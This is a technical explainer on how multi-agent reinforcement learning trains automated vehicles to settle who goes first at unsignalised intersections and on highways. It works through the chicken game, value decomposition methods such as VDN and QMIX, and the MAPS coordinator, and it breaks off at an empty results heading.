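# How groups of automated vehicles coordinate overtaking and intersections without signals

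## What must automated vehicles decide when their paths conflict?

An automated vehicle's driving decisions are made by software. When several automated vehicles need the same stretch of road at the same moment, each must decide whether to go, give way or make room, and their decisions must be compatible. Traffic lights set the order at many junctions. At unsignalised intersections, which have no lights, and on the open highway, the vehicles settle the order among themselves or follow signs and rules. One way to prepare them for this is multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several vehicles learn by trial and error in a shared environment, almost always a simulated one.

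Suppose four automated vehicles reach an unsignalised intersection within the same second, one from each side. The vehicles from the north and the south are going straight on and could cross together. The vehicle from the east is turning left, across the path of the one from the west. If all four crossed one at a time, there would be 24 possible orders, and any of them would work as long as every vehicle followed the same one.

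Paths can also conflict on a highway. Vehicle A is in a queue behind a lorry doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and could overtake at 30. To pass safely, it must gain perhaps 60 metres on the lorry, which takes 12 seconds. Vehicle B, in the overtaking lane, is 50 metres behind A and doing 35 metres per second, so it will catch A 10 seconds after A pulls out. A can overtake safely only if B slows down or goes by first. Vehicle C, between A and the lorry, is also about to pull out into the same gap.

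### Three levels of driving decision

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard best known for its six levels of automation, also divides driving effort into three parts. Strategic effort is planning the trip, including whether, when and where to go and by what route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, which includes choosing a speed and deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration to stay in lane or avoid a sudden obstacle.

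Engineers who build driving software divide the task in roughly the same way. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, describe a widely used pipeline of route planning, behaviour planning and trajectory planning. Route planning looks for a good path to the destination and can ignore surrounding traffic. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre, such as following, changing lane or yielding. Trajectory planning then computes the positions and speeds needed to carry it out, typically by minimising a cost function while keeping within the vehicle's dynamic limits and avoiding occupied space. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) also places overtaking, merging and intersection crossing at the middle level.

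Deciding which vehicle goes first belongs to that middle level. Confusingly, researchers often call decisions at this level "high-level" because they compare them with the steering and braking below and ignore the route.

The boundary with the level below is not clean. A vehicle doing 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, so a decision to yield 30 metres before the crossing is no decision at all. Hu and colleagues note that the ideal would be to plan behaviour and trajectory together, but that this makes a complex optimisation problem which is slow to compute. Safety is another reason to keep the levels apart: it is hard to guarantee what a learned planner will do in unusual cases, so developers mostly confine learning to the upper levels. Conventional methods work underneath as a safety layer, a component outside the learned policy that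 checks its actions and replaces unsafe ones. (A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does.)

### Connected vehicles and mixed traffic

A vehicle with only cameras, radar and laser ranging can measure where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving, but it has to guess what they will do next. A connected vehicle is an automated vehicle that also exchanges radio messages, called V2X (vehicle-to-everything) messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes links to other vehicles, to infrastructure and to the cloud. The infrastructure may be a roadside unit, a computer with sensors and a radio that can observe nearby vehicles or direct them.

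The term "connected" gives little information about the quality of the connection. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) prescribes no radio protocol and describes communication needs by properties such as delay, range, security and the content and quality of the information. Delay alone can matter a good deal. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 metres while its position report is delayed by half a second.

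In mixed traffic, automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, who don't use common software and mostly signal only with their indicator lights. Hua and colleagues list both mixed traffic and reliable communication among the open problems for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) on real roads.

### The two-car crossing as a game

Two cars are enough to show the core of the problem. Cars A and B arrive at a crossing, and each must choose to go or yield without knowing the other's choice. If one goes and the other yields, the car that goes gets 1 and the car that yields gets 0. If both yield, they lose time and each gets −1. If both go, they crash and each gets −100. These numbers are illustrative. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

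| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

Game theorists call this structure chicken. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) uses two-by-two games of this type to model yielding at uncontrolled intersections, but it infers the payoffs from behaviour observed in a traffic simulator rather than predicting behaviour from known payoffs.

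A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has two obvious ones, in which either A goes and B yields or B goes and A yields. Both outcomes are fine, but nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other. If the two cars run the same deterministic software and have mirror-image views of the crossing, they will choose the same action, so both will go or both will yield.

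A policy can escape this only by randomising. Let each car go with probability *p*. A car that goes then expects (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−100), which is 1 − 101*p*. A car that yields expects (1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × 0, which is *p* − 1. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise each car would simply pick the better option:

1 − 101*p* = *p* − 1, so *p* = 2/102 = 1/51.

Each car goes about 2% of the time. Both yield with probability (50/51)², so about 96% of meetings are standoffs in which neither car proceeds. Both go with probability (1/51)², which is one crash in 2,601 meetings. The desired outcome, in which exactly one car crosses, occurs in only the remaining 4% or so. The expected payoff for each car is −0.98, hardly better than a guaranteed standoff.

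The cars do badly mainly because they have no way to tell their roles apart, not because they are selfish. Suppose both cars care only about their combined payoff and a designer picks the best single value of *p* for the pair. Each car's average payoff is then −1 + 3*p* − 102*p*², which peaks at −0.978 when *p* = 1/68. The cars crash a little less and stand still a little more than selfish cars would, but they gain almost nothing.

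Changing the penalties makes one failure rarer but the other more common. If a crash is scored at −1,000, the equilibrium probability of going falls to 1/501 and standoffs rise to 99.6% of meetings. If the crash stays at −100 but a standoff is scored at −10, perhaps because the passengers are in a hurry, each car goes about 10% of the time and the cars crash once in 102 meetings.

Trying again after a standoff can take many rounds and still end in a crash. If both cars kept choosing at random, each with probability *p* = 1/51 of going, until at least one went, they would need about 26 rounds on average, and one meeting in 101 would end in a crash. This is only a rough picture, because a properly analysed repeated game would have a different equilibrium. Reacting to each other does not reliably break the symmetry either. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues study one model in which each player responds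 to the other's last move, with a parameter for how much chance affects the response. Without chance, two cars that have both yielded will both start, then both brake, then both start again. Robotaxis have got into standoffs on public streets.

If both cars know a rule that whoever arrives first goes first, neither has a reason to break it. The second car would get −100 instead of 0 by going, and the first would get −1 instead of 1 by yielding. Standoffs and crashes both drop to zero, and if each car arrives first half the time, the average payoff rises from −0.98 to 0.5.

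"First to arrive goes first" is a convention, a shared rule that works only because others follow it too. "Last to arrive goes first" would work equally well if everyone followed it, because arrival order only gives the cars different roles and doesn't change how bad a crash or a delay would be. If a car that follows first arrival reaches an intersection before a car on its right that follows priority to the right, both will go and could crash.

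A traffic light coordinates vehicles from outside. *Correlated Equilibrium*, a set of game theory lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the light as a fair randomising device that signals one agent to go and the other to wait. Such an arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player, after receiving its instruction, expects to gain by disobeying it while the others obey theirs. Without a light, something else has to supply the shared signal, such as a rule, a radio message, a roadside unit or behaviour the vehicles learned in training.

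### From one move to a Markov game

A real crossing lasts several seconds and involves more than two vehicles, each with an incomplete view. The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which several agents act repeatedly and their actions change the situation they face. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) specifies the game's elements for a simulated intersection with five vehicles.

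| Element | Meaning | At their intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Those who decide | Three learning vehicles; two others drive through at a constant 20 m/s |
| State | The full situation at one moment | Position and velocity of every vehicle |
| Observation | What one agent receives of the state | Its own position and velocity, plus four numbers from a central coordinator |
| Actions | What an agent can choose | Raise or lower the target speed by 5 m/s, once a second |
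| Transition | Probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | The simulator's rules of motion |
| Reward | Score for each step | +50 for crossing, −300 for a collision, −5 for any other step |
| Discount | How much less a later reward counts | A factor γ, below 1, for every step |

The transition to the next state depends on all the vehicles' actions at once. Three learning vehicles with two possible actions each have 8 combinations per step, while ten vehicles with four possible manoeuvres each have more than a million. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that most earlier reinforcement learning for driving took the perspective of a single vehicle, which leads to self-centred and possibly aggressive driving.

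An automated vehicle can have very little information about the traffic around it. The learning vehicles at this intersection do not observe one another at all, so their only information about other traffic comes from the coordinator's four numbers. In other designs, a vehicle detects its neighbours but not their destinations, or misses a car hidden behind a van.

Lifshits and colleagues wanted the collision penalty to outweigh any accumulated delay. A vehicle that crosses on its eighth step receives seven penalties of 5 and then the reward of 50, for a total of 15 before discounting. A trial stops after 50 steps, so a vehicle that waits throughout loses 250, less than the 300 for a collision. Discounting can reduce the effect of the collision penalty, however. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps ahead counts as a loss of about 105 in the present decision, instead of 300.

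The aim of training is to find policies that make the expected discounted total as large as possible. When the vehicles work as a team, that total is

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ Rᵢ ],

where Rᵢ is the reward of vehicle *i* at step *t* and E denotes the average over everything that chance can do.

The type of game depends on what the agents see and whether they share a reward. In a plain Markov game, each agent may have its own reward and all of them see the full state. If they see only part of it, the game is partially observable. If they also share one reward, it is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Traffic researchers use this label somewhat loosely. Lifshits and colleagues call their problem a Dec-POMDP although each vehicle has its own reward. The name fits because the objective is the sum of these rewards, which can serve as the shared reward. Hua and colleagues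 found that most of the applications they surveyed were cooperative in this sense. Cooperation is a convenient assumption for a fleet under one operator, but a much stronger one for unrelated vehicles on a public road.

The problem is hard even when the vehicles share a reward. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent must act on local information alone. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that these agents generally lack the running estimate of the situation that a lone decision-maker can use to summarise its history. A vehicle would also have to reason about what the others have seen.

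The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps and vehicles. If a vehicle has two actions, two possible observations after each action, and five steps, a complete plan must specify an action for each of 31 possible histories. That gives 2³¹ plans, about two billion, for one vehicle and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans for two. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With MARL, policies only need to do well in the situations they meet in training.

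### What traffic rules leave open

Automated vehicles can resolve most conflicts by obeying traffic law, without learning conventions of their own. But priority rules depend on some difference between the vehicles, and sometimes there is none. If four vehicles arrive at an intersection together from four sides, each has another on its right, so under a rule of giving way to the right they must all wait. A rule that the first to arrive goes first fails in the same situation. It is also unreliable when vehicles arrive almost together, because each must judge the order from its own sensors. Two vehicles that arrive a tenth of a second apart may reach opposite conclusions.

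On a three-lane highway, two vehicles can move towards the same gap in the middle lane, one from each side. A rule against unsafe lane changes applies to both but does not determine which should take the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016 that driving in such situations is partly a negotiation.

A street too narrow for two vehicles to pass is harder still. Parked cars line both kerbs, two vehicles meet halfway along, and one of them has to reverse. A rule may establish which should have waited at the entrance, but both are already in the street. It makes sense for the vehicle with a driveway or wide spot close behind it to reverse, but the other vehicle may be unable to detect that space. If more traffic has closed up behind each of them, whichever reverses needs the vehicle behind it to reverse too.

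## How does multi-agent reinforcement learning train vehicles to coordinate?

When traffic rules don't specify who goes first, vehicles can learn a convention through training. A simulator puts them in the same kinds of conflict many thousands of times, and a learning algorithm makes the choices that turned out well more likely. Training is difficult because every vehicle keeps changing its behaviour while the others are learning how to respond to it.

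### The training loop

One round of training goes like this:

1. The simulator sets up some traffic and gives each learning vehicle its observation.
2. Each vehicle's policy picks an action. Now and then the vehicle acts at random instead, so that it also tries things it doesn't currently favour.
3. The simulator moves all the vehicles at once and returns a reward and a new observation to each.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policies, and the loop goes back to step 2 until the vehicles have crossed, crashed or run out of time.

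Donatus, Ter and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, sort algorithms by what they adjust in the last step. Value-based methods learn a number Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting well from then on. The best-known of them, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every step:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

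Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ the next situation, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. Suppose a vehicle nearing a crossing has a Q-value of −20 for speeding up. It speeds up, receives a reward of −5 for the elapsed step, and reaches a situation where the best action has a Q-value of 30. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target value is −5 + 0.9 × 30 = 22, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from −20 to −15.8. In modern versions, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, and the algorithm trains it on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores past steps.

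Policy-based methods skip the values and directly raise or lower the probability of each action. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V(s), the reward to expect from a situation on average. After each step the algorithm computes the advantage,

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and makes the action more likely if this is positive. If the critic had put the vehicle's starting situation at 10 and its next one at 30, speeding up would have an advantage of 22 − 10 = 12. Most policy-based methods learn only from fresh experience, so they tend to need more simulation than methods that can reuse old steps.

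### Why independent learning is unstable

The simplest way to train several vehicles is to run this loop separately for each one, treating the others as part of its environment. In the two-car crossing game, suppose each car's reward is the cars' combined payoff, which is −200 if both go, 1 if exactly one goes and −2 if both yield. If car B goes with probability *q*, car A's average reward is 1 − 201*q* for going and 3*q* − 2 for yielding.

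Early in training B acts at random, so *q* is one half. Going is then worth −99.5 to A and yielding −0.5, so A learns to yield, and B does the same. Going becomes the better choice once *q* falls below 1/68. When each car goes only 1% of the time, going is worth −1.01 and yielding −1.97, so both have a reason to start going again. Each car keeps learning the right response to how the other behaved earlier, but the other's behavior has since changed.

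When several vehicles learn at once, the environment changes from each vehicle's point of view, even though the road and the rules stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) cites an older result in which independent Q-learners failed at a two-player game with one move and three actions each, because neither could distinguish its partner's exploration from chance. A replay buffer makes the problem worse because many of its stored steps show how the partner used to behave.

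One fix is to make each learner optimistic, so that it ignores any result that would lower an estimate, on the assumption that its partner was probably experimenting. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that this provably works in deterministic settings if there is only one best joint action. The crossing has two best joint actions, and going and yielding can each lead to a payoff of 1, so an optimistic car has no way to choose between them.

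### Centralised training with decentralised execution

At the other extreme, one controller could choose every vehicle's action. This removes the non-stationarity, but the number of joint actions multiplies with each extra vehicle, and the vehicles would still depend on the controller when driving on the road after training.

Most methods combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm uses information about all the vehicles, such as their exact positions and chosen actions. Afterwards, the central part is discarded and each vehicle acts on its own observations. Hua and colleagues report that most multi-agent algorithms work this way. They also list three drawbacks: a central trainer can require a lot of resources at scale, agents must share sensitive data, and training stops if the trainer fails. These drawbacks matter most when real vehicles supply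 the data, because a simulator already has every vehicle's position in memory.

#### Sharing one network

Designers commonly give all the vehicles a single policy network, a practice called parameter sharing. This speeds up learning considerably because every vehicle's experience trains the same network. But sharing a network also recreates the problem of the two identical cars, which had no way to take different roles.

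*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that sharing a policy can limit how well agents coordinate. In one game, two agents receive a reward of 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. If they share a policy that picks the first action with probability *p*, the expected reward is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 0.5. With separate policies, a policy-gradient learner can reach the full reward of 1.

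The same thing happens at the crossing. If A goes with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, the expected team payoff is

−2 + 3*p* + 3*q* − 204*pq*.

Suppose car A goes with probability *p* and car B with probability *q*. A's expected reward changes by 3 − 204*q* per unit increase in *p*, and B's by 3 − 204*p* per unit increase in *q*. If A goes slightly more often than B, A has the larger incentive to go, so the gap widens until A always goes and B always yields. Two cars with a shared policy always have the same probability of going, so they settle at *p* = 1/68, where both yield almost every time and neither gets through.

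Fu and colleagues then tried a longer version, much like two vehicles meeting in a narrow street. Two agents start at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge and must swap ends, each losing points at every step according to the distance it has left. Over three training runs, agents with separate policies averaged −0.48, the best possible score, and so did agents that shared a network but received an identity number as an extra input. Without the number, agents that shared a network averaged −0.64.

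Identity numbers also helped in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of video-game test battles. In a five-against-six battle, the median win rate was 89% with identity numbers, 35% without them and 44% with separate networks. Separate networks did badly in some of the larger battles, probably because there were too many of them to train. A fixed team can number its members, but cars that meet on a public road have no agreed numbering, so they need something they can all observe, such as arrival order or direction of approach.

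#### Critics that use everyone's information

A critic is only needed during training, so it can use information that no vehicle will have on the road. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, 2017) trains one critic per agent and gives it the other agents' observations and actions. This helps with non-stationarity because, when B's action is one of the inputs, the value of both cars going stays at −200 however often B goes. In a longer encounter, later rewards still depend on how the others' policies change. The critic's input also grows with each added vehicle, which makes large groups hard to train.

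MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a later algorithm, uses a critic to estimate the value of the overall situation and limits how far each update can change a policy. Fu and colleagues built on it for their StarCraft tests, where policy-gradient methods beat a strong value-based method on nine of ten maps.

#### Who deserves the credit

A shared reward does not separate one vehicle's contribution from another's. Suppose two cars, A and B, are still choosing at random whether to yield or go, so the average team payoff is −50. Then A yields, B goes, and the team gets 1. A critic that estimates only the average payoff gives each car an advantage of 51, the difference between 1 and −50.

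A counterfactual critic separates the two cars' contributions by comparing one car's possible actions while keeping the other car's action fixed. If B goes, A's reward is −200 for going and 1 for yielding. The average is −99.5, so yielding is 100.5 better than average. If A yields, B's reward is 1 for going and −2 for yielding. The average is −0.5, so going is 1.5 better than average. A method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) uses this comparison.

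Poor credit assignment can produce a "lazy agent". Sunehag and colleagues saw this when they trained two agents as a single controller. One agent learned something useful, and the other learned to do nothing because its attempts to explore got in the first one's way. Suppose two vehicles meet at a crossing, and A has learned to go while B still acts at random. Most of B's attempts to go end in a crash, so B learns never to go. Waiting works while A is in the way, but if B still waits after A has left, it blocks the vehicles behind it.

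### Value decomposition

Another way to share out the credit is to learn the team's total value as a combination of one estimate per vehicle. Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) simply add the estimates:

Qtot = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) estimate the value of the vehicles' joint action, Qtot, as the sum of one estimate, Qᵢ, per vehicle. Each Qᵢ depends only on vehicle *i*'s own observation and action, or its history of them. During training, the algorithm compares Qtot with a target based on the team's reward and uses the error to update every vehicle's network, so no vehicle needs a reward of its own. On the road, each vehicle takes the action with its own highest estimate. Because Qtot is a sum, these separate choices also maximise it. In a series of two-player maze games, VDN did better than both independent learners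 and a single controller, particularly when the agents also shared weights and received role information.

QMIX, from 2018, allows any combination that satisfies a monotonicity condition:

Qtot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Qtot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*

If one vehicle's estimate rises, the team's estimate can't fall. So when each vehicle picks the action it estimates to be best, their joint action still maximises Qtot. A mixing network computes *f*, and a second network sets the mixing network's weights based on the full traffic situation *s*, keeping them at zero or above. The vehicles need neither network after training. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX did better than independent learning, VDN and COMA in the StarCraft battles, especially the harder ones.

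The condition means that under QMIX, a vehicle's ranking of its own actions cannot depend on what the other vehicles do at that moment. This is a limitation at a crossing, where vehicle A should go if vehicle B yields and yield if B goes.

### What the crossing game does to a sum

The crossing game is small enough that we can work out exactly what VDN would learn. We assume that the cars explore uniformly, so all four joint actions are equally common, and that the algorithm finds the sum with the smallest squared error.

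The average payoff over the four joint actions is −50. It falls by 49.5 to −99.5 when a given car goes, and rises by 49.5 to −0.5 when that car yields. The best-fitting sum therefore starts from −50, subtracts 49.5 for each car that goes and adds 49.5 for each car that yields. Splitting the −50 evenly between the two cars gives each a value of −74.5 for going and 24.5 for yielding. The last column gives the best fit under QMIX's condition.

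| | True team payoff | Best sum (VDN) | Best monotone fit (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go** | −200 | −149 | −200 |
| **One goes** | 1 | −50 | 0 |
| **Both yield** | −2 | 49 | 0 |

When each car chooses the action with the highest VDN estimate, both yield. The estimate for both yielding is 49, but they get −2, and because their situation doesn't change, they keep yielding. The estimate is too high because VDN adds the two cars' values, which counts the benefit of preventing a crash twice, even though only one car needs to yield.

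QMIX's estimates are much closer to the true values, but its cars yield too. QMIX can keep the crash at −200 and everything else near 0 only if each car values yielding above going. The crash penalty causes this. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) analysed a game with the same structure but no crash penalty, in which the two good joint actions earn a reward of 1 and the two bad ones earn 0. They found that QMIX has two best fits for that game, each of which leads the agents to one of the good outcomes.

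The same undervaluing can lead agents to avoid situations that require coordination. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-step game in which one agent first chooses between a safe state with a modest reward and a risky state with a higher reward if both agents then coordinate. VDN underestimates the value of the risky state, so the agent chooses the safe one. A car trained this way might stay behind a lorry because overtaking requires another driver to make room.

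#### Adding arrival order

With uniform exploration, letting each car see which of them arrived first changes nothing. The rewards are the same whichever car arrived first, so the best sum is also the same, and both cars still yield.

The result is different if the cars mostly follow one order while they explore. Suppose the first to arrive goes 99% of the time and the second yields 99% of the time. The best sum now values that order at 0.98, close to the true value of 1. It values the opposite order at −199, which is badly wrong but does no harm, because greedy cars follow the usual order.

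The convention that the first car goes and the second yields lasts only if the cars rarely experiment. Going has the higher expected return for the first car only while the second goes less than 1 time in 68. If each car acts at random in a fraction ε of its decisions, and half of those random actions are "go", ε must stay below about 3%. At 10%, the first car's expected return is −9.05 for going and −1.85 for yielding, so the convention breaks down. The cars also need an initial bias towards one order, which a designer could provide by starting them from a policy that copies an ordinary priority rule.

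### Methods that can represent a crossing

Weighted QMIX is designed to correct the fit by giving full weight to errors on promising joint actions and a smaller weight, between 0 and 1, to errors on the rest. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues proved that with a small enough weight, the fit recovers the best joint action. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found payoffs for which this fails in practice, because the learner moves away from the best joint action whatever the weight.

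The same flaw appears in the crossing game. With full weight on "A goes, B yields" and a weight of 0.1 on the other three joint actions, the best monotone fit values every outcome except the crash at 0.75, with a total weighted error of about 0.8. The best fit that makes A favor going has an error of about 2,020, because it must value a crash at least as highly as "B goes, A yields". So "A goes, B yields" ties for the highest team value, as the proof guarantees, but each car's own values still favor yielding.

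Tao and colleagues address this by running the fit in rounds. After each round, they subtract the payoff of that round's joint action from all the payoffs and set any negative results to zero. At the crossing, the standoff is chosen in the first round, with a payoff of −2. Subtracting that leaves 3 for each order in which one car goes, and 0 for both the standoff and the crash. QMIX can then settle on one of the two orders because the crash penalty is gone. However, every vehicle must know the previous round's joint action, and the stopping test compares values computed from all the vehicles' histories, so cars would need to exchange information while driving.

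Researchers tested the multi-round method against older ones in a hunting game with eight agents, where catching prey takes at least two agents and an agent that tries alone receives a penalty. With no penalty, every method did well. As the penalty rose to 5 points, agents trained with the older methods mostly stopped trying to catch prey and scored about zero, while those trained with the multi-round method kept the highest score.

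QTRAN, from 2019, learns an unrestricted value for every joint action alongside a VDN-style sum, and uses penalties to make both give the same joint action the highest value. In principle, it can represent many more games than QMIX can. But the crossing game has two equally good answers, and no pair of individual preferences can represent both. Fu and colleagues proved that every method that obtains the best joint action from separate greedy choices has this limitation. If a designer broke the tie by making one order slightly better, for example by slightly reducing the reward when the later car goes first, QTRAN could represent the game. In practice, its penalties are difficult to optimise, and it has done poorly in complex environments such as StarCraft.

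Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, instead removed QMIX's monotonicity condition. They showed that if agents mostly act greedily while exploring, wrong solutions become unstable and learning tends to move away from them. In one test game, the best joint action gave a reward of 12, a mismatch gave −12 and the safe options gave 0. Ordinary QMIX learned a safe option, while the unconstrained version learned the best joint action. Their proof covers only a single decision with a unique best joint action, so it doesn't apply to a crossing where two joint actions tie for best.

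#### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph keeps a separate value for each pair of vehicles that affect one another:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum covers individual vehicles and the second covers connected pairs. Some versions average the terms instead of adding them. With two cars there is one pair, and its table can represent the values −200, 1, 1 and −2 exactly.

To choose an action, each vehicle sends its connected neighbours the best value it can offer for each of their possible actions. At the crossing, A sends B a value of 1 for going, because A would then yield, and 1 for yielding, because A would then go. The values are correct but equal, so the cars still need arrival order or some other tie-break.

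*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) used a single neural network for all pairs of agents, which made coordination graphs practical for larger problems. It tested them in a hunting game with eight agents, where the reward was 10 for a successful catch and -2 for a solo attempt. VDN, QMIX and independent learners all ended with a score of 0. A graph connecting every pair of agents came close to the best possible score in every run. QTRAN also learned the game, but needed far more experience. Graphs that linked the agents only in a line, a ring or a star succeeded in some runs and failed completely in others.

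Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, far fewer than their possible joint actions. At an intersection, a designer might leave out pairs whose paths never cross, such as two cars going straight in opposite directions, but sparse graphs have given inconsistent results, so some caution seems warranted. The vehicles must also exchange numerical messages before each decision, so this method suits connected vehicles or a roadside unit. Message passing is guaranteed to converge only when the connections form no loops, though a small correction to the messages often helps when they do.

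### Attention, learned messages and hierarchies

The number of nearby vehicles changes constantly, which is hard for a neural network with a fixed number of inputs to handle. Graph neural networks instead treat vehicles as points and their relationships as links, and learn how to combine information along the links. Attention networks compute a weight for each neighbour, so a car about to cross the vehicle's path can count for more than one driving away. Böhmer and colleagues note that researchers have used graph networks both inside individual agents and as central critics. Neither use by itself determines which of two identical cars goes first.

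Vehicles can also learn what messages to send each other. In DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), from 2016, each agent produces a message along with its action values, and the receiver takes the message as an extra input. During training, the error in the receiver's decision passes back through the message to the sender's network, so the sender learns to send messages that improve the receiver's choices. Hua and colleagues describe later refinements, such as NeurComm, which keeps incoming messages separate to avoid losing information, and IMAC, which learns when to send messages and how to keep them short.

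When two cars decide at the same time, telling each other what they saw may not help, because they saw the same thing. Fu and colleagues instead had agents decide in turn, each knowing the choices already made. In a game where four agents had to pick four different numbers, only 24 of the 256 joint actions earned a reward, matching the 24 possible orders in which four cars can cross one at a time. Separate policies always settled on one of the 24, while agents that acted in turn learned all of them and could adapt to whatever the first agent did. Deciding in turn requires a dependable communication link, and training took longer.

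Hierarchical methods train separate policies for choosing manoeuvres and for carrying them out, and the upper policy decides only every few seconds. A vehicle that takes 12 seconds to overtake and decides ten times a second makes 120 decisions before it learns whether the manoeuvre succeeded. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per decision, a reward at the end counts for only 30% of its full value when the manoeuvre starts. If the upper policy decides every three seconds, it makes four decisions and the reward counts for 96%. According to Hua and colleagues, hierarchies help when rewards are rare or late, but they are hard to design and to transfer to new settings.

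### Which methods driving researchers use

Most of these algorithms date from 2016 to 2021, and driving research still relies on them. In studies surveyed by Hua and colleagues, lane-changing systems used MAPPO and QMIX, among others, and one system for vehicles driving in close formation used MADDPG. Among recent driving papers, *COIN* (2026) cites MADDPG, VDN, QMIX and attention-based critics, and *CoopDistill* (2026) cites MADDPG and QMIX. *IntNet* (2026), which is about vehicles that communicate, cites DIAL. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches VDN and QMIX but warns that a sum cannot represent many coordination tasks.

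A method's reputation may be a poor guide to how it would handle a crossing. Much of QMIX's reputation comes from StarCraft, where, Tao and colleagues point out, one unit's action in a single step has little effect on the result. Böhmer and colleagues likewise concluded that the StarCraft battles probably don't contain the kind of problem that VDN and QMIX failed to solve in the team's hunting game. At an intersection, by contrast, one car's decision to go can turn a payoff of 1 into −200.

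## How have vehicles been trained to cross intersections without signals?

Researchers have tried most of these methods at simulated intersections. Their designs differ mainly in which computer decides the crossing order and how much each vehicle knows about the others. MAPS (Master-Agent Proto-plan System), which Lifshits and colleagues published in July 2026, is a good main example because its vehicles coordinate through just four numbers. The earlier example of a Markov game used the five-vehicle intersection from MAPS.

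### How MAPS works

In MAPS, a central neural network called the master receives the position and velocity of every vehicle. Once a second it computes four numbers between −1 and 1, called a proto-plan, and broadcasts them to all the vehicles. Each vehicle runs a second network, the worker, which uses the proto-plan and the vehicle's own position and velocity to choose whether to speed up or slow down. The worker cannot choose to hold a steady speed.

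During training, the master learns which four numbers in a proto-plan lead to good crossings, and the workers learn how to respond to them, without anyone assigning the numbers meanings. In many earlier hierarchical systems, the upper level issues explicit commands, such as telling one vehicle to yield and another to proceed, and the number of possible commands multiplies with each extra vehicle. A proto-plan stays the same size however many vehicles there are.

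All the workers in MAPS are copies of one network, but unlike the identical cars in the two-car crossing game, they can take different roles because their vehicles are in different positions. The same proto-plan might cause a vehicle from the north to brake and one from the east to speed up, much as drivers on two roads respond differently when a traffic light changes. Neither the master nor the workers receive the vehicles' intended turns, so the master can only infer them from the layout of the traffic or detect them once a vehicle starts to turn.

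As before, each vehicle receives 50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for any other step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The master's reward at each step is the lowest reward among the vehicles that have not yet finished. Suppose one vehicle crosses and receives 50 while two others wait and receive −5 each. An average would give the master about 13, but the minimum gives it −5, so letting one vehicle through while the others wait does not increase the master's reward at that step. When Lifshits and colleagues used the average instead, the success rate in testing was only 80%.

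Training took 900 simulated crossings, in three blocks of 300. The master and worker networks learned together in the first block, only the workers learned in the second, and only the master learned in the third. Freezing one network reduces non-stationarity because the other can adapt to behavior that stays fixed. Training also started with a single learning vehicle, and two more were added once it had learned to cross. Training took about 20 minutes in total on a CPU.

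### What the MAPS tests found

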